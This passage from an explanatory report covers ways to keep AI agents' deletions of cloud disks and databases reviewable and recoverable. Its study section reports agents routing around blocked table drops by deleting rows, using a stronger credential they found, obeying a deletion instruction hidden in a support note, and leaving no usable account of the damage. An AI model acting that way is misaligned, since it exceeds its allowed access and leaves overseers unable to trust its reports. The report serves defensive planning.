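Before changing anything, Terraform can produce a plan that lists every resource it would create, change or destroy, with a total for each type of change. If a company manages its 200 disks through Terraform, the plan for deleting them would list all 200, with details such as size and tags. A reviewer could notice that one has a "production" tag, or that the total is 200 when the team expected 150. Terraform can also save the plan and apply it later, so the reviewer checks the same list of changes that Terraform carries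 out.

The EC2 dry run checks only whether the agent has permission to act, so it can't replace a plan. If the agent is allowed to delete both an empty disk and the disk with the customer records, the dry run returns the same result for both.

A Terraform plan covers only what Terraform manages, so it may not list backups that the provider would delete along with a database. It also doesn't show what a disk holds or who needs it. The plan helps only if someone reads it before the command runs, and automatic approval prevented that review at DataTalks.Club.

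### What an approval request must show

A good approval request includes facts about the resource that the reviewer would otherwise have to look up. DoorDash, the food delivery company, does something similar when agents remove old feature flags, which are settings that turn parts of a program on or off. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes how an agent first looks up each flag's current state in production, then writes a report with the value it proposes to make permanent and the files that would change. An engineer checks the proposed value before any cleanup starts. If the company abandoned a feature, the live setting shows that no customers have it, which keeps the agent from assuming the feature succeeded and turning it on for everyone.

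For the storage job, the request for the disk with the customer records might contain the following.

| What the request shows | Example | Earlier case in which it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The resolved resource | "Customer records", 100 GB, created in 2019, with its identifier | Atlassian, where the identifiers referred to whole customer sites |
| Its environment | In the production account, with no environment tag | PocketOS, where a staging task led to a production deletion |
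| Its dependants | One quarterly billing job, last run 76 days ago | The Kiro outage, where a live service relied on the deleted environment |
| The recovery route | No snapshot and no Recycle Bin rule, so nobody can restore it | DataTalks.Club, where the snapshots disappeared along with the database |
| The total number of deletions | One of 200 in this job, 139 already done | DataTalks.Club, where the target was a whole platform instead of a few duplicates |

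An identifier is "resolved" when a program has looked it up and shown what it refers to. The recovery route should include who can restore the disk and the deadline for doing so. The total should include deletions from earlier runs.

An ordinary program should collect these facts from the provider, because an agent that has wrongly decided a disk is useless will probably describe it as useless. Auto mode's classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations for the same reason. If the program can't find the owner or the recovery route, it should enter "unknown" in the request instead of leaving the field blank, because a tired reviewer can easily take a blank field to mean there is no problem. The program also needs to recheck the facts just before the deletion and cancel the approval if anything important has changed.

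The testers' attention declined after 50 requests, so the company should send one list instead of 200 separate requests. The disks that nobody could restore would go at the top, and the ones with working snapshots below. The reviewer could then spend most of the time on the first few lines, and reject the disk with the customer records without holding up the other 199.

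## Keeping deleted data recoverable

Even a reviewer with good information will sometimes approve the wrong deletion, so the company also needs a way to get the data back.

With delayed deletion, the provider accepts the request but destroys the data only after a fixed wait. A recycle bin is similar, except that users can usually see what's in it and may be able to empty it early. A company can also keep a copy: a snapshot taken just before the deletion, a backup that nobody can alter for a set period, or a backup in an account that the agent can't reach. The table compares these for the 200 disks, assuming that the provider charges full price for a disk awaiting deletion and that every backup costs as much as a snapshot.

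| Safeguard | Mistakes it covers | How long it lasts | Cost for 200 disks | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | Wrong deletions that someone notices quickly | 48 hours at Railway | About $110 | Nobody notices in time |
| Recycle bin | The same, with more time to notice | Often 7 to 30 days | About $370 to $1,600 | Permission to empty the bin |
| Snapshot before deletion | Wrong deletions that take months to notice | As long as the company keeps it | $1,000 a month | Permission to delete snapshots |
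| Unalterable backup | Deletion of both the data and ordinary backups | A period fixed in advance | $1,000 a month, with no way to stop early | Data that nobody backed up |
| Backup in a separate account | Loss of everything in the main account | As long as the company keeps it | $1,000 a month, plus copying | A credential that works in both accounts |

Delayed deletion and recycle bins protect only against deletion. If an agent overwrites the customer records with test data, the disk is still there and nothing goes into the bin. A snapshot taken just before deletion doesn't help either, because it copies the test data. The company needs regular backups, kept long enough that at least one is older than the mistake.

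Some recycle bins are also easy to bypass. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that holds deleted image-recognition projects for 30 days, with permissions that control who can trash or restore each type of item. But users can empty the trash immediately, so an agent with permission to do that can destroy a project by trashing it and then emptying the trash.

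### How soon somebody notices

Delaying permanent deletion helps only if someone notices that the data is missing before the delay ends. Suppose an agent deletes a disk at a random point between two of its regular uses, and the disk's owner notices the next time they need it. The table shows the chance that they notice in time.

| How often the disk is used | 48 hours | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
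|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 7 days | 29% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every 30 days | 7% | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Every 90 days | 2% | 8% | 33% | 100% |
| Every 365 days | 0.5% | 2% | 8% | 25% |

Cleanup automation does worse than this because it waits for a quiet period and so tends to delete a disk soon after its last use. Only the 90-day option would let someone recover the accounts disk from the earlier example, because nobody would miss it for 76 days.

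A short delay before permanent deletion works much better for live systems, where people notice a loss within minutes or hours. It is a good default for a hosting company because customers would notice a missing production database almost immediately.

### What Railway changed

Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway delayed deletions for 48 hours only when customers made them through its website. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS lost its data, another customer's volume disappeared after a deletion through the API, which agents and scripts use. When the customer asked whether any copy survived, an employee replied in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, that the 48-hour delay didn't apply to API deletions, which were immediate and permanent.

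Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced that deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours, and gave the PocketOS case as the reason. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups as well. Otherwise, a customer could recover the volume but still lose its backups. In a technical post, Abdelwahab describes a program that calculates a deletion time and records it on the volume, instead of deleting the volume immediately.

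During those 48 hours the volume is frozen, so nobody can attach it or read its files. Railway emails the workspace's administrators a link to cancel the deletion. Its support bot explained this in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, after a user tried to access the data by reattaching the volume.

The new delay would probably have been enough for PocketOS. The rental firms had noticed by Saturday morning, and an administrator would have had until Sunday afternoon to find the email. Instead, Crane had to wait until Monday 27 April, according to his message in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

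Delaying deletion can also cause problems. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user couldn't set up a replacement volume because the deleted one still counted against their storage limit, so they asked how to force the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the user meirelon saw deleted volumes still on the list, assumed the commands had failed and kept repeating them. An agent could easily make the same assumption and look for a more forceful way to delete the volume. Showing each volume's deletion date in the list would prevent some of this confusion.

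Railway's change also doesn't affect what happens inside a volume. If an agent connects to a database and deletes its records, the volume itself isn't deleted, so the 48-hour period never starts.

### Copies the agent can't delete

In September 2026, TechRadar's *'I broke something'* described how Claude Code deleted about 48,000 of a developer's files. The agent was clearing out a test folder that contained links to the developer's live files, and the cleanup followed the links. The project used Git, but the stored versions were on the same computer and the cleanup destroyed them too. Git could still list thousands of filenames but couldn't restore the files' contents. The account comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

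A copy stored elsewhere protects data from an agent only if the agent can't delete that copy too. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted the final syllabus and a year of lecture notes of William Baude, a University of Chicago law professor, while he was at lunch. He later recovered them through Dropbox, an online file storage service. The agent had offered to try again through a browser if he couldn't restore the files himself, so it may have been able to reach the Dropbox account as well.

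One way a company can guarantee that deleted data stays recoverable is to use backups that the provider refuses to change. *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (Snowflake, 2026) describes backups in Snowflake's data storage service that no user, role or agent can alter or delete, not even the account's administrator. Snowflake sells the feature, but it is right that an agent can reach a backup kept in the same account under roles the agent has.

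The disadvantage is that nobody can delete an unalterable backup made by mistake. Keeping copies of all 200 disks for 90 days costs about $3,000. If an agent sets the period to ten years instead, the company must pay $120,000. An agent that can create these backups therefore needs limits on their size and duration.

The other way to keep deleted data recoverable is to store backups in a separate account. It's safer for a program in the backup account to fetch the copies than for the production system to send them, because a credential that can write to the backup account may also be able to overwrite existing backups. The backup account should have its own encryption keys, so that the copies stay readable if an agent deletes the production key.

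Copies also go out of date, as PocketOS found with its three-month-old backup. More frequent backups cost more, but a single copy of each of the 200 idle disks is enough because nobody is writing to them.

### Deleting in stages

A company can also switch something off and wait to see who complains before deleting it. Administrators sometimes call this a scream test. The schedule below allows 92 days for complaints because that is the length of the longest quarter.

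| Step | Day | How to undo it | Cost per disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the machine or detach the disk | 1 | Start or attach it again | None |
| Wait through a full cycle of use | 1 to 92 | Attach it again | $24 |
| Take a snapshot and test it | 93 | Not needed | A few cents |
| Delete the disk | 93 | Build a new disk from the snapshot | None |
| Let the snapshot expire | 183 | Nobody can | $15 |

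The order matters because each step is harder to undo than the one before. During the wait, reattaching the disk takes minutes and brings back everything, including the identifier that other programs use. After day 93, recovery depends on the snapshot. Nobody has written to the disk for three months when the snapshot is taken at the end of the wait, so restoring it doesn't erase later work, as restoring an older copy could.

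The 200 disks are already unattached, so the first step is done. The company only has to watch for anyone attaching one during the wait and take that disk off the list. This will protect the accounts disk from deletion and won't disrupt the accountants.

Suppose the company finds four in five of the disks that somebody needs during the wait, which cuts the risk per disk from 0.5% to 0.1%. With the earlier figures for the value of the data and the reliability of snapshots, the $4,800 spent on waiting reduces the expected loss by $40,000, to $10,000. The company saves $14,400 in the first year after paying for the wait and spends $3,000 on snapshots, so after subtracting the expected loss it gains $1,400. If it took snapshots and deleted everything today, it would lose $33,800.

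The schedule doesn't cover a disk that somebody uses once a year. Keeping each snapshot until day 365 would cost another $30, or $6,000 for all 200, which is more than the gain. The company could limit the longer period to disks whose purpose nobody can explain. For the 12 disks with missing or misspelled tags, this would cost $360.

The agent's credential can allow it to take snapshots and delete disks, but a separate program should remove the snapshots on schedule. That program should send the owner a list of expiring snapshots a week in advance. Without that notice, the owner could be caught by surprise, as UniSuper was when a term ended without a warning and it lost its systems.

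### The lost television season

In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the Swedish reality series *The Challenge* and that the backup had failed. The raw footage survived, but the production team has to edit the whole season again. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says the premiere moved from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027.

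The agent's role is not well confirmed. The claim comes from unnamed sources who told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to the server holding the edit. According to Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, the broadcaster TV4 at first confirmed a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about AI. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4's programme director later denied that an agent had acted on its own, and that the channel then said its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff and "not AI". Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

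TV4 confirms the loss and the failed backup but denies the part about AI. "The human factor" might include someone giving an agent too much access, but outsiders can't tell because TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private.

The failed backup would have been just as damaging if a person had deleted the edit. Mastiff presumably treated the backup as usable, since it did not make another.

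### Testing a restore

The only good way to find out whether a backup works is to restore it. For a disk, this means building a new one from the snapshot in an account where it can't interfere with anything, opening the data, and comparing it with something recorded beforehand, such as the number of customer records. The tester should use the permissions that the night-duty engineer would have, because a restore that works only for an administrator can't be done while the administrator is away.

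The test should also record how long the restore takes. AWS took 24 hours to restore DataTalks.Club's database, which may be fine for course records but not for a payment system.

This report's calculations assume that snapshots recover 90% of lost data, and a company can check its own rate by running test restores. Ten successful restores in a row are weak evidence of reliability, because they would still happen about 35% of the time if one restore in ten failed. After 29 in a row, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten fail. A test disk costs about 27 cents a day, so 29 tests cost about $8 plus staff time. The tests should include disks of different ages and with different encryption keys.

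### Scripted mistakes in four database engines

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, a November 2026 study, provides the most detailed measurements of what people can recover. It compares database engines such as PostgreSQL and MySQL, the programs that store records and carry out commands on them. The researchers filled each engine with data from an invented shop and marked every 50th production record as protected. They counted a loss as permanent if a mistake destroyed or wrongly altered protected records and the engine's own recovery tools couldn't restore them.

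In the scripted part of the study, a program, not a language model, made 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting every row in it, on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. It repeated them with different permissions and filters, and with and without a backup, which gave 792 combinations.

The table shows what happened when the user had full permissions. It leaves out mistakes that don't apply to an engine.

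| Engine | Mistakes that caused permanent loss without a backup | Mistakes that caused permanent loss with the vendor's minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | None |
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | None |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | None |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | None |

The backups, set up according to each vendor's documentation, restored all the protected records that were lost. Without backups, the database engines produced nearly identical results. They differed only when the mistake was dropping a table inside a transaction, a group of changes that a user can cancel before making them final. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table when the program cancelled the transaction, but MySQL and MariaDB had already made the deletion final.

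These were ideal conditions for restoring a backup. The researchers had just made the backup, nobody had changed any data since, and they restored it either immediately or ten minutes later. The result shows that the vendors' instructions work when someone follows them, but not how often a real company's backups would work.

On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the data also didn't remove a user account with full privileges that one of the mistakes had created. Anyone recovering from an agent's mistake on these engines should check the list of users as well as the records.

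In the scripted part of the test, the vendors' least-privilege settings blocked every attempt to drop a table, but only a quarter of the mass deletions and none of the mass updates. A staging cleanup that ran on production by mistake got past every permission setting and filter because the account was allowed to delete rows in both places. The backup was the only safeguard tested that dealt with this weakness, which is the same one as in the 200-disk example.

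### Live agents in nine engines

In the other part of the study, six small language models acted as agents in 9,468 trials on nine engines. They received ordinary requests, such as freeing space on a nearly full database or resetting a staging system, each with a hazard that the request didn't mention. None of these trials had a backup beyond what the engine keeps by default, so they don't test whether a backup would have undone the agents' mistakes.

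The table covers the main tasks and the four main models, with 432 trials per engine for each permission setting. "Original records" leaves out trials in which the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table.

| Engine | Permanent loss, default settings | Permanent loss, least privilege | Original records lost, default settings | Original records lost, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
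| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | Not applicable | About 6% | Not applicable |

The agents using Cassandra were no more careful, and destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 trials. But Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table, and the researchers could recover the data every time. The one permanent loss under least privilege came from an update, which doesn't trigger a snapshot.

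ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default. This and a similar feature for detached tables reduced the number of trials with losses from 68 to 17. However, the researchers ran the recovery within seconds, and a person who noticed a dropped table after the default eight minutes would be too late to recover it this way.

More than half of the permanent losses under default settings were less serious than they sound. In 215 of the 392 trials with such losses, the agent destroyed only the backup copy of the orders, and the originals survived. In 154 of those 215, the request was to remove everything except five named tables, and the backup wasn't one of them. In the other 61, the agent dropped the backup to free space. A company that kept its backup next to its data like this would discover the loss only when it next needed the backup.

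Least privilege barely reduced the loss of original records on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse. The settings stopped agents from dropping tables but let them delete or change rows. When PostgreSQL or MySQL blocked a command to drop or empty a table, some agents deleted rows from the same table in their next command. Between a third and a little over half of the losses on these four engines came from an instruction to delete cancelled orders, hidden in a customer support note.

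On Valkey and Kafka, the settings blocked the commands that had caused most of the damage, and the losses of original records stopped. On Valkey, the main such command was one that empties an entire database. Agents in the study also sometimes used a stronger credential they came across.

An agent's own account is a poor guide to what needs restoring. In one study, the agent left no usable account of the damage in at least 149 of the 739 trials where damage occurred (about 20%), usually because it ran out of turns before writing its report. The researchers recommend comparing the database's state before and after the agent runs.

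The percentages in the table are rough. Each engine's 432 trials came from only 36 differently worded requests, each run three times on each of the four models, and the repeats nearly always gave the same result. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of engine, with permanent loss ranging from 3.0% to 16.8% across the models under default settings. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the rates could be quite different for the models that companies pay for. MySQL may also do better in practice, because it normally keeps a log of changes that can help rebuild data, and the researchers cleared that log before each trial.

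The researchers also added many of the analyses after seeing the first results, including the recovery test behind Cassandra's zero and the separate count of original records. Three of their seven preregistered hypotheses met their criteria, two of them largely because of how the tests were set up. They disclose all this, as well as the fact that they maintain LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool. They have released their data, so others can check the counts.

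### Whether recovery invites carelessness

Good backups might make people careless, because a team that knows it can restore any disk has less reason to read the list of deletions closely. Snowflake comes close to recommending less careful review when it argues that unalterable backups help companies give agents more autonomy.

Any carelessness that backups encourage would have to cause many more mistakes to cancel out their benefit. If a wrong deletion destroys $500,000 worth of data and causes $20,000 of disruption, each mistake costs $520,000 without a backup. With a backup that works 90% of the time, the average cost falls to $70,000. The company would have to make more than seven times as many mistakes before it was worse off than with no backup. Carelessness about the backups is more dangerous, because if one stops working and nobody notices, it can't restore the deleted data.

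This calculation applies only to damage that a backup can repair, which rules out disclosure. Extra copies may make disclosure more likely, since each one is another place from which data can leak. Unalterable backups can also keep a customer's details after the customer has asked the company to erase them. The database study doesn't help to measure the risk of disclosure, because its test of how often agents reveal protected records was planned but never built. A company that gives an agent more freedom because it has good backups should limit that freedom to deleting and changing data, and still require a person's approval for anything that sends data out.

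Backups also only partly protect against downtime. Even with Railway's new delay, the rental firms would have had no bookings until an administrator found the email and clicked the link. *The Challenge* still had all its raw footage, but the season will be at least a month late. A slow restore would do very little harm for the 200 idle disks because hardly anyone is using them. But if a disk supports a live service, the company has to review its deletion as carefully as if there were no backup, unless it can tolerate being offline for as long as the restore takes.
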